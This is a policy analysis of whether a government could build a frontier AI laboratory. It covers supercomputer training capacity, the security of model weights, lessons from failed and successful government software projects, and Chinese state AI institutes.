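Breakdowns also disrupt training more than ordinary scientific computing. If one scientist's job crashes, the other users carry on, but the chips in a training run have to combine their results after every batch, so a single failure can stop thousands of them. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The run still kept going more than 90% of the time because Meta's software restarted most of the work automatically. The Frontier supercomputer's parts failed about as often in its first year, so a government centre would need similar software and engineers on call at night.

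### What the laboratories have trained

The most relevant technical test was at Oak Ridge. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters. Training takes at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so the largest model needed at least 14 terabytes. Each of Frontier's GPUs has 64 gigabytes (the paper counts half of an AMD card as one GPU), so holding one copy of that model for training took at least 219 GPUs.

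The team divided the work in three ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the network between GPUs. They have to exchange results after every layer, so it works best inside a single node, where connections are fastest.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different GPUs, and the text moves through them as on an assembly line. Some GPUs sit idle while the line fills and empties.
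- Data parallelism runs several copies of the whole arrangement on different text and averages the results.

The standard training software was written for Nvidia chips, so the team had to convert it to run on Frontier. After a long search for good settings, they reached a utilization of 38% on the smallest model, 36% on the middle one and 32% on the largest. The laboratory's engineers were evidently competent at this work, given that Meta reported 38% to 43% the following year for its big Llama run, which used Nvidia chips and far more of them.

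But they only measured speed and did not train the models to completion. The trillion-parameter test used up to 3,072 GPUs, about 4% of the machine. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training this model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2×10^26 operations (FLOP). At the measured speed, that would take 20 years on 3,072 GPUs, or about ten months on all of Frontier if it lost no efficiency at that size. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out nine months before the paper, probably took about 2×10^25 FLOP, or about 50 days on Frontier under the same assumptions.

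Argonne's AuroraGPT project set out to build a model with a trillion parameters, starting on a small part of the Aurora supercomputer, according to TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*. The language models Argonne has trained to completion are much smaller. *AuroraGPT*, a summary from Argonne's computing centre, ALCF, describes the project as a pilot and shows a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. That training took about 8.4×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/450 of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A presentation also called *AuroraGPT* shows a model with 2 billion parameters training stably through 7 trillion tokens, which takes the same amount of computation.

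The comparison with Meta is a little harsh, although AuroraGPT was not a rival to commercial models of its date. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes the project as internally funded, from money Argonne may spend on research it chooses. Much of the effort went into making the software work on Aurora's Intel chips. According to ALCF, the developers cut one preprocessing step from about an hour to two minutes.

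The Genesis Mission has mostly turned to companies for its models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the start-up Reflection AI would be the model provider at the national laboratories. In August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Another start-up, Arcee AI, is building the first, Genesis-Science-1. According to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee will secure the computing, prepare the data and train the model. The laboratories will supply scientific material, set realistic research tasks and judge the results.

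Arcee AI expects Genesis-Science-1 to have around a trillion parameters and promised it by the end of 2026. The company does not appear to have released it by early December. Even if it arrives on time, the model will not be unusually large, since Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released an open-weight model of that size in July 2025. It may still be better at running simulations or repairing old Fortran programs, the tasks Arcee and the laboratories are designing it for.

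This division of labour is probably sensible. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) puts the cost of Arcee's previous large model, with 400 billion parameters, at about $20 million. A laboratory would have struggled to match that cost while still learning how to train such a model. But the laboratories will not learn much about pretraining by checking someone else's model.

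### A large training run on Lux

By late 2026 the government did have a machine suited to training. If Lux reached a utilization of 40%, it would perform 8×10^18 operations per second, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 ÷ (20×10^18 × 0.4) = 1.25×10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

The table applies the same calculation to some existing models. The computation figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are outside estimates.

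| Model | Developer and year | Training computation (FLOP) | Time on all of Lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, 7 billion parameters | Argonne, by 2025 | 8.4×10^22 | 3 hours |
| Trinity Large | Arcee, 2026 | About 1.3×10^24 | 2 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | About 2×10^25 | 29 days |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | Meta, 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 55 days |
| Example run | None | 10^26 | 145 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 | About 4×10^26 | 19 months |

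A run of 145 days would be enough for a very good model. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes post-training. A reply to that post points out that "most" does not rule out a higher figure for the strongest models, which may well have used more.

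But 40% is optimistic. The utilization figures from Frontier and Llama 3.1 are shares of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and chips usually fall further short of their peak in 8-bit work. Meta reported a speed for an 8-bit run in 2025 that works out to about 20% of its H100s' theoretical peak. At that utilization, the example run would take Lux 290 days.

Even at 40%, the run would use about 1.74 million node-hours, nearly all of the Genesis Mission's half of Lux for a year. All 278 of the mission's first projects would have to do without the machine.

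The bigger problem is that a laboratory needs far more computing than its final training runs use. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had about a hundred times as much computing power as Lux. At the same utilization, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a day and a half, or about 250 a year, which is far more than the number of models it released.

Most of the rest goes on experiments, and even small ones add up. If a laboratory runs twenty tests, each comparing a model that uses a new idea with one that does not, and each model takes 2% as much computing as the final run, the tests together take 80% as much. A frontier laboratory has hundreds of people with ideas to test. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so a government that matched the 10^26 FLOP but used methods from 2023 would get a much worse model.

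Some large runs also fail. In April 2025 Meta announced Behemoth, a model that probably needed about 5×10^25 FLOP, and then held it back when its results were disappointing. On Lux, a failure of that size would waste around 75 days. A company with a hundred times the computing power would lose less than a day, so it can take more risks.

Serving users is the other large use of computing. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, a third of what it needs in training, so once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, serving has used as much computing as training. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At that volume, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach that point in about two days, though Google spreads the load over many models, and small ones probably handle much of it. A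 state laboratory could refuse outside users, but its own researchers would still want models to write their code, and much of post-training consists of having the model attempt tasks, which uses computing in the same way as serving.

### Lockwood's case that government cannot catch up

Glenn Lockwood, the supercomputing engineer who calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI, also doubts that government could keep pace even if it had the staff. Industry already leads in research and in the size of its machines. A data centre of, say, 50 megawatts sounds big to a government agency but is ordinary to a cloud company. Companies can build wherever there is land and power, while politics influences where public money goes. The government's annual budgets also vary too much for partners or employees to rely on them.

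Lockwood argues that organisations with impatient customers get better over time at building and running large machines. If a government supercomputer is a year late, some cosmologists wait a year to run a larger simulation, whereas a company whose cluster is a few months late may lose a lot of money to a competitor. Lockwood therefore thinks the government should concentrate on what industry neglects, such as 64-bit simulation and the safety of AI systems, and work with companies instead of duplicating their work.

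At the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres drew 38 times as much power as Lockwood's example. Even scientific computing now has to compete with AI for equipment. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the November TOP500 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centres took up new hardware. Chip designers are also favouring the more profitable AI market, and in 2025 Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit capability from one of its main AI chips.

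The point about customers fits Aurora's long delay, though Lockwood accepts that developing new technology for a supercomputer is risky for anyone. Lux is a fairer test because it uses chips that were already on sale. Its delay was much shorter than Aurora's, but slightly longer than the American lead over Chinese laboratories in early 2026.

Lockwood's argument is weaker on whether government could train a good model at all. Dash and colleagues came fairly close to industry's efficiency on unfamiliar chips. Arcee needed only $20 million, and Swiss public institutions trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, using far more computation than AuroraGPT. The laboratories could probably train a respectable model a year or two behind the frontier if they had the machine time. But Lockwood is probably right that a programme starting from the existing computing centres could not keep up with the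 frontier.

A government that took over a working company would start with clusters designed for training, contracts for more of them, and impatient customers. The customers would help only if the government kept serving them.

### Protecting the parameters

A state laboratory would also have to stop other states from stealing its models. The parameters of a large model fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copies them gets the result of all the training. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, the middle ones should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees, and the fifth should stop the best intelligence agencies even when they make the theft a top priority. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. This is one of the better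 arguments for government involvement, since the weapons laboratories have protected secrets from such opponents for decades, though with some famous failures.

Lux lacks the protections needed for classified work. It has the same "Moderate" controls as Frontier, which permit export-controlled data, and outside customers share the machine. Oak Ridge plans to add a somewhat stricter tier for military technology and health records, but that would not make Lux suitable for classified work either.

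El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer for classified programs, is closer to what a secret laboratory would need. Livermore also has a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified research. In 2025, Los Alamos put OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer and then moved that machine to a classified network. So the government can already run a commercial model on a classified network. Training one there is harder, because hundreds of people need to change the code every day.

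At the higher security levels, a laboratory would isolate the cluster from the internet, limit how fast data can leave it, require two people to approve sensitive actions and check equipment for tampering before installing it. Only cleared operators could enter. The extra construction cost is probably tolerable. If the building and its power supply make up 30% of the price of a data centre, and security makes them a third more expensive, the total rises by 10%.

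Delay could do more harm. If inspections and approvals held up a new cluster for six months, a rival that quadruples its computing power each year would meanwhile double it. When the cluster opened, the state laboratory's computing power relative to that rival's would be half what it had planned.

Daily work would also slow down. An engineer on an isolated network cannot simply download a corrected program or let the chip maker log in to investigate a fault, and AI agents can help only if the laboratory runs its own copies on that network. If these restrictions reduced each researcher's output by 20%, Greenblatt's formula for research progress implies that the laboratory would advance about 12% more slowly, or need 31% more computing to compensate. The 20% is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the actual loss for AI research.

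The strictest security would also be hard to combine with offering a model to the public. A company serves its models from data centres in many places, each with a copy of the parameters. A government could keep its best model at one guarded site and sell access to an older one, but customers who want the best would go to a competitor.

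## Managing software work: what government programmes show

Most of the daily work at a frontier laboratory is programming, and governments already run thousands of software projects. The typical public project finishes close to its budget, but a minority overrun enormously. In the best-documented failures, poor management did more damage than programming difficulty.

### How often software projects overrun

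*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with results for 1,471 projects, 92% of them from public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six averaged a cost overrun of 200% and ran nearly 70% over schedule. These figures imply that the other five-sixths averaged about 8% under budget. An agency could therefore run several projects in a row without trouble and still badly underestimate its risk.

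A larger study gives a better idea of how bad the worst cases get. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, had cost data for 4,677 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its managers had planned, but 495 projects, about 11%, cost more than twice as much. Above that point, overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. From the published exponent, the chance that a project which has already doubled its budget will end up costing more than *x* times the budget is:

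(x ÷ 2)^−1.3

Of the projects that double their budgets, 41% go on to quadruple them and 12% reach ten times the original figure. The chance of doubling again stays at 41% however far a project has overrun, so a manager cannot assume that a project at four times its budget is nearly finished. This is probably because the parts of a large system depend on each other, so one fault forces changes elsewhere, which cause more faults. A computer simulation of such chain reactions produced a similar pattern.

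Public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times. This difference is weak evidence against governments, because a few extreme cases strongly affect both averages, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the power law fitted the two groups. The comparison also favours companies, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached supplied data, whereas federal agencies had to answer freedom of information requests. Neither group includes cancelled projects. Since the firms ranged from banks to manufacturers, the study cannot show how a government compares with a company like Google.

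Some of the risk factors would apply to a state AI laboratory. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) found that, in a sample of 1,355 public projects, each extra year of work added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. Projects that their own staff described as unique were three times as likely to go badly over budget. Half of the recent projects also had their budgets cut along the way, by an average of 75%. A frontier laboratory has no end date, its staff would have good reason to call it unique, and it could not survive a cut of that size.

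### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the website where Americans buy health insurance if their state has no marketplace of its own. When it opened on 1 October 2013, 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as officials had expected, and the site began to fail within two hours. Six people chose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people and concluded that the most serious problem was the lack of a clear leader.

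The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible, had divided the work into 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to an earlier review by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Information got lost between the companies, and the one that built the login system did not know that every visitor would have to pass through it. CGI Federal, which built the core of the site, warned that few of its staff knew the unusual database CMS preferred, but CMS told it to use that database anyway. Seven people held one of the director's posts over about five years.

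CGI Federal was using agile development, in which programmers build and test a small piece every couple of weeks and adjust the plan as they learn. The method is meant to help a team find out early if it is building the wrong thing. Here it mostly made it easier for officials to keep changing the requirements, sometimes in the middle of a two-week cycle, and they were still doing so well into 2013.

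The last step before launch was security approval. A federal system needs an authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts responsibility for its security risks. Testing was still incomplete four days before the launch, so the head of CMS signed a temporary six-month authorization, and the launch went ahead on schedule without the testing being finished.

The repair of HealthCare.gov took two months. The government put one experienced manager in charge and recruited engineers from leading technology firms to work beside the existing CMS and CGI staff. They kept most of the code, postponed features that could wait, and bought monitoring tools. Before then, the team often learned from CNN that the site was down. The site worked 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen plans.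 The estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014.

The programmers were probably not the main problem, since many of the same people fixed in two months what they had failed to build in two years. After the launch, technical staff could make decisions quickly and officials stopped adding requirements. This happened because the President's most important law was at stake. An AI laboratory could not expect that much attention every time a training run went wrong.

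### Virtual Case File and Sentinel

The FBI failed twice to replace its paper case files before it succeeded. In 2001 it hired the contractor SAIC to modernise its investigative software, and after the September 11 attacks it asked for an entirely new system, the Virtual Case File. SAIC delivered a version in December 2003, which the FBI rejected because it did not work as a case management system. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) lists poorly defined and slowly changing requirements, weak contracting and management turnover among the causes. The FBI abandoned the project in 2005, after spending $170 million. It wrote off about 700,000 lines of code worth $105 million, according to Newswise (2005).

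The auditors advised the FBI to freeze its main requirements before it signed another contract. In 2006 the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to build a replacement, Sentinel, in four phases for $425 million. By 2010 it had spent about $405 million and completed two phases, and an outside assessment predicted that the rest would take six more years and $351 million. Loose requirements had ruined the first project, but Sentinel ran into trouble despite its detailed plan. In both cases the FBI had too few technical staff to direct the contractor or judge its work early on.

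The FBI then took over the work. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011) records that the bureau cut Lockheed Martin's team from about 135 people to 10 and planned to finish within a year for $32.6 million. Sentinel opened to all employees in July 2012, about nine months late.

The official total of $441 million for Sentinel is too low. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel* (2012), that figure omits about $30 million for FBI employees, $6.2 million for extra hardware, and some $60 million for two years of upkeep that the earlier budget had covered. Excluding upkeep, finishing Sentinel in-house cost roughly $70 million, about a fifth of the outside estimate.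 Part of the saving came from dropping planned functions and keeping the old system running for some purposes.

Sentinel also had problems. In a later survey by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, most employees said it helped the FBI, but only 42% of those who used its search tool said they often found what they needed. Most special agents said Sentinel made them less productive because they had to spend more time labelling their documents.

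Lerner (2026), in *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, counts at least 18 government bodies that oversaw one or both FBI projects. Few of their members knew much about building software, so they mostly checked plans and paperwork. Several bodies had to approve any large change, which slowed the work and made it hard to tell who had decided what. In Lerner's count, 11 of the inspector general's reports recommended better project management practices and one recommended hiring technical talent. Lerner argues that the overseers punished departures from the plan, which discouraged the FBI from abandoning a bad one.

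That seems right about Sentinel's early years, but the inspectors did better once they had a working product to examine. The FBI had described the search tool as flexible and powerful, and only the inspectors' survey showed how often it failed. A trial can reveal just as much. When 743 employees used Sentinel for a day in October 2011, it broke down twice, and the FBI learned that it needed more hardware. Lerner wants overseers to demand live demonstrations within months of funding a project. A state AI laboratory could do this quite easily, because it can test even a half-trained model.

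### ECSS and Kessel Run

In 2004 the Air Force began trying to replace hundreds of logistics systems with one, the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS), using standard commercial software. It spent more than $1 billion over eight years and got nothing usable, according to Federal News Network. The John Locke Foundation reports that continuing would have cost another $1 billion, with nothing ready for use until 2020. *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013) records that the Pentagon cancelled ECSS in December 2012, a month after the Air Force recommended doing so.

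In *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases Report on ECSS Program*, Senator John McCain blamed unclear aims, weak leadership and a culture that resisted change for the programme's failure. Standard software saves money only if an organisation adopts the procedures the software was written for. Otherwise programmers have to rewrite it to suit the old procedures. That may explain why about a quarter of the standard software projects in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's study went badly over budget, compared with 18% of all projects. A government that moved a private AI laboratory onto federal payroll, purchasing and security systems would be taking on a small project of this kind while the laboratory was trying to train models.

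Kessel Run, which the Air Force set up in 2017, worked very differently. It grew out of a small project at the American air operations centre in Qatar, where officers had been planning in-flight refuelling on a whiteboard. Programmers sat with the officers and built a working tool in about four months. The Air Force said the tool saved hundreds of thousands of dollars a day in fuel.

In 2018 Kessel Run also obtained a continuous authorization, under which security officials approve a team's methods and monitor its systems instead of reviewing each release. It could then update its software in days or hours instead of months. In 2022 the Qatar centre became the first to plan its daily air operations without the old planning system, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software*.

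By then Kessel Run had grown to 1,179 people, 863 of them contractors, according to a RAND count cited in Carahsoft's *Kessel Run*. In August 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF software factories* reported that the Air Force had 17 "software factories" and was already thinking of reorganising them. In March 2025, the magazine's *Air Force software factories* described Kessel Run as changing how it operated, over some critics' objections. Kroger, a Kessel Run veteran, writes in *Defense Software Factories Need a Major Reset* that many software factories slid into "innovation theater" and rarely shipped software that users wanted.

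The Air Force evidently found it easier to create one fast team than to spread its methods. The Pentagon as a whole had the same difficulty. In 2023 GAO found that 40 of 45 weapons programmes said they developed software in continuous short cycles, but only 12 had trained their managers and staff to do so. A private laboratory's working methods would probably survive a takeover only if most of the managers who used them stayed.

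### Government technologists since 2025

After the HealthCare.gov repair, the Obama administration created two permanent teams of technologists in 2014. The US Digital Service, in the White House, sent engineers to agencies with troubled projects. 18F, in the General Services Administration, built software for other agencies and charged them for it. These teams were the closest the civilian government came to having a reserve of experienced software managers.

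The second Trump administration dismantled both. On its first day it renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort. In February 2025 the administration dismissed around 40 of the service's roughly 200 staff, and 21 more resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. On 1 March it closed 18F, which had about 90 staff.

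Good software did not protect a team's work either. Both groups had helped the tax service build Direct File, a free website for filing tax returns. About 300,000 people used it in 2025, twice as many as the year before, but the administration withdrew it before the 2026 season. Tax software companies had lobbied against it from the start. A state laboratory that sold access to its models would compete with companies much richer than these.

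US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, is meant to rebuild some of this capacity. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists, several times as many as the two older teams had. Most will be early in their careers and serve for around two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. But CMS and the FBI mainly lacked experienced people with the authority to make decisions, and most Tech Force recruits will have neither the experience nor the authority. Their postings will also be only slightly longer than the 22 months it took to finish Sentinel in-house.

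The Pentagon has bought AI instead of building it. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Over a million people had used it within about two months. So the department can distribute finished software quickly, even under its own security rules. But the rollout is very little evidence that the department could write such software, since the companies had already trained the models.

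### How similar an AI laboratory would be

HealthCare.gov, the FBI systems and ECSS were administrative systems that contractors built for other people to use. They had to connect to old databases and satisfy several offices that wanted different things. Programmers at an AI laboratory mostly write for themselves and their colleagues, and often find out the same day whether something works. That should make their work much easier to manage. The Exascale Computing Project, in which scientists wrote programs for their own fields and finished within budget, supports this. But serving a model to the public is more like HealthCare.gov, with logins, payments and sudden surges in users.

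Signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications, is probably a closer comparison. The US National Security Agency employs its own mathematicians and programmers, handles large amounts of data, and works in secret. Some of its software is good enough that outsiders use it. Ghidra, a tool for working out what a compiled program does, has been popular with security researchers since the agency released it in 2019.

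The same agency had a failure much like the FBI's. It hired contractors to build Trailblazer, a system for sifting intercepted communications, and abandoned it in 2006 after reportedly spending more than $1 billion. A small team inside the agency had already built a rival system, ThinThread, for about $3 million. The $3 million figure comes from ThinThread's developers, who later became whistleblowers, and the public version of the official audit is heavily redacted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Trailblazer or Ghidra is more typical of the agency's work.

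Weapons software has a longer but patchy public record. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* reports that weapons programmes are making more use of modern software methods. But Defense Daily's *Sentinel Software Development "Slower Than Anticipated," GAO Says* reports that GAO found software for a new nuclear missile, also called Sentinel, was progressing more slowly than expected. The comparison with missile software, which has to work the first time, is probably too harsh on an AI laboratory, which can usually correct a mistake the next day.

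The evidence therefore suggests that the risk is greatest if a government hires contractors to build a new laboratory's software to a specification. The risk would be much lower if it took over a working laboratory and left the technical managers in charge, though it would rise later if officials began requiring their approval for each change or divided the work among outside firms.

### AI coding agents

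AI agents could also speed up programming at public agencies. The best public-sector trial is probably one by the British government, which gave AI coding assistants to more than 1,000 technical staff in about 50 public bodies between November 2024 and February 2025. Staff reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day, about an eighth of their working time. They used only 15% of the assistants' code unedited. These assistants mostly suggested code for a person to accept or reject, whereas current agents can complete whole tasks. The trial therefore probably understates what agencies could save now.

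However, faster programming would not have prevented most of the delays described here. CMS's contractors spent months waiting for officials to settle the rules for HealthCare.gov. After the failed trial of Sentinel in 2011, the FBI took five months to install $6.2 million worth of hardware. If writing and testing code takes 40% of a project's schedule, agents that do that part four times as fast would shorten the whole project by 30%, and eliminating that part entirely would shorten it by 40%.

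Agents may help more by changing who does the work. If a few federal programmers with agents could replace a contractor's team of 135, an agency could repeat what the FBI did with Sentinel far more easily. It could also discard a bad first version without losing $105 million. The programmers would need the skill to judge the agents' code and permission to release it. At an agency that reviews every release separately, faster coding would mainly lengthen the queue for security approval, so a state laboratory would need something like Kessel Run's continuous authorization from the start.

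## State AI institutes in China and the United Arab Emirates

China and the United Arab Emirates have each built AI institutes with public money. In June 2021 a Beijing institute announced the largest language model in the world, and in May 2023 an Abu Dhabi institute had the highest-ranked open model. Each had fallen well behind private companies within about two years. Neither institute was subject to US civil service pay or clearance rules, so those rules cannot be the only reason state laboratories struggle.

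### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing city government set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as a nonprofit in November 2018 and gave it 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat. BAAI spent part of its money on researchers at other institutions. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) describes a plan to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, each with more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) a year. This was a cheap way to get excellent people, but most of them also had another employer, often a university such as Tsinghua.

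BAAI has had a good deal of freedom. It is one of Beijing's ten "new-type" research institutions. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), these institutions get stable long-term funding and more say over what they study and how they spend, and the city judges them by milestones over long periods. Since the 1990s, reviewers have been asking the US Energy Department to treat its laboratories in much the same way.

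BAAI's best-known model, WuDao 2.0, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But it was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, so its size was a poor guide to how much computation had gone into it. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 100 scientists from several organisations worked on the model. BAAI later released a larger one, BaGuaLu, with 14.5 trillion parameters.

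In 2022 Google's DeepMind showed that laboratories had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. GovAI's *Trends in China’s LLMs* dates the end of the race to build bigger models to that result. BAAI may have pursued size partly because a parameter count is easy to explain to the officials who pay for a project, although several companies made the same mistake.

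WuDao 3.0, released in June 2023, was a family of much smaller open models. BAAI has since concentrated on software tools, robotics and applications. In June 2026 it released four agents, including one that reads heart scans and one that helps scientists with research (郑, 2026, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*). BAAI's president said the heart-scan agent was as accurate as the best heart specialists at the Beijing hospital that helped develop it. Such an agent could be very useful in small hospitals, but developing it is a different job from building the most capable general model.

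### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city government's backing, has stayed closer to the frontier. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the AI company SenseTime, which worked with the laboratory on InternLM, a language model with 104 billion parameters, in 2023. The laboratory kept training its own language models from scratch until early 2025. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes how it used some of them inside models that also handle images.

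The Shanghai AI Laboratory now builds its main models on top of a company's models. *Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory's report on its first large model for science, says that the language part is based on Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had published a few months earlier. The laboratory trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. By the usual estimate, Alibaba had already done about 85% of the total training computation.

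In February 2026 the laboratory released the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) repeats a description of it as the largest open science model in the world. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory expanded Intern-S1 to four times its size and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, and training efficiency fell by only about 20%, which is good engineering. The model uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, so the extra training took about 8×10^23 FLOP. The Energy Department's Lux could do that in little more than a day at 40% utilization.

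The latest version, from August 2026, has 397 billion parameters. According to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, a smaller version started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The larger one probably did too, since Qwen3.5 also comes in a 397-billion-parameter size, though the laboratory does not appear to have confirmed it. The table shows some results from *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), and higher scores are better. The American column gives the best score among GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

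| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Best American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal structures (MP20) | 67.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Scientific reasoning (SciReasoner) | 64.0 | 45.0 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 61.2 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Automated research (ResearchClawBench) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
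| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 84.6 |

The huge lead on crystal structures is less impressive than it looks, because MP20 comes with 27,136 training examples and the companies' models had probably never been trained on anything like them. On the general tests, the laboratory's model does respectably but is behind. It is much better than Qwen3.5 at programming, so if it did start from Qwen3.5, the laboratory's post-training was very effective. The laboratory ran most of these tests itself, and the comparison leaves out Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, which The Wire China names alongside GLM-5.2 as the Chinese state of the art. American companies have also released stronger models since.

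### Peng Cheng and Zhejiang laboratories

Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, has mostly supported the work of others. It has its own language model, PengCheng Mind, but MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes its main role as bringing companies, universities and computers together. Huawei developed its PanGu language models on its own chips with the help of the laboratory's machines. The laboratory and Huawei also lead the China Computing Net, which is meant to connect the country's computing centres so that users can buy computing power as they buy electricity.

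The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Laboratory in Hangzhou in 2017 as a joint venture. It works on computing systems and AI for science, and in 2025 it helped launch 12 satellites that process data in orbit. It has never been a leading developer of language models.

### What the institutes gave the companies

The institutes' largest contribution was probably people. Several researchers from the WuDao project went on to lead well-known start-ups (Jiang 2024, *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*). Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led WuDao, co-founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Yang Zhilin, who also worked on WuDao, founded Moonshot in 2023. Both co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced GLM, a design that WuDao used, and Z.ai's models still carry the name. Two of China's best AI companies therefore have roots in a project that the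 Beijing government paid for, although Tsinghua deserves at least as much credit and Zhipu already existed when WuDao began.

The institutes also publish tools that companies use. BAAI's embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning, are very popular, and the Shanghai laboratory makes a widely used program for extracting text from PDFs. The institutes now adopt methods from companies too. For example, Intern-S1's low-precision training follows DeepSeek's approach. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has benefited much less from the institutes than Z.ai or Moonshot has.

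### Why Chinese companies lead

Computing is the easiest explanation to test, because the size of the main training runs is roughly known.

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2023 | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.0×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
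| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 |
| Intern-S1, added training only | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 8.4×10^23 |
| Intern-S1-Pro, added training only | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026 | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 7.9×10^23 |

The companies used only three to six times as much computing. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months and put the cost at $5.6 million, about a tenth of what BAAI received in its first two years. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, and DeepSeek's parent had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the American export controls. Still, a city government could have matched this.

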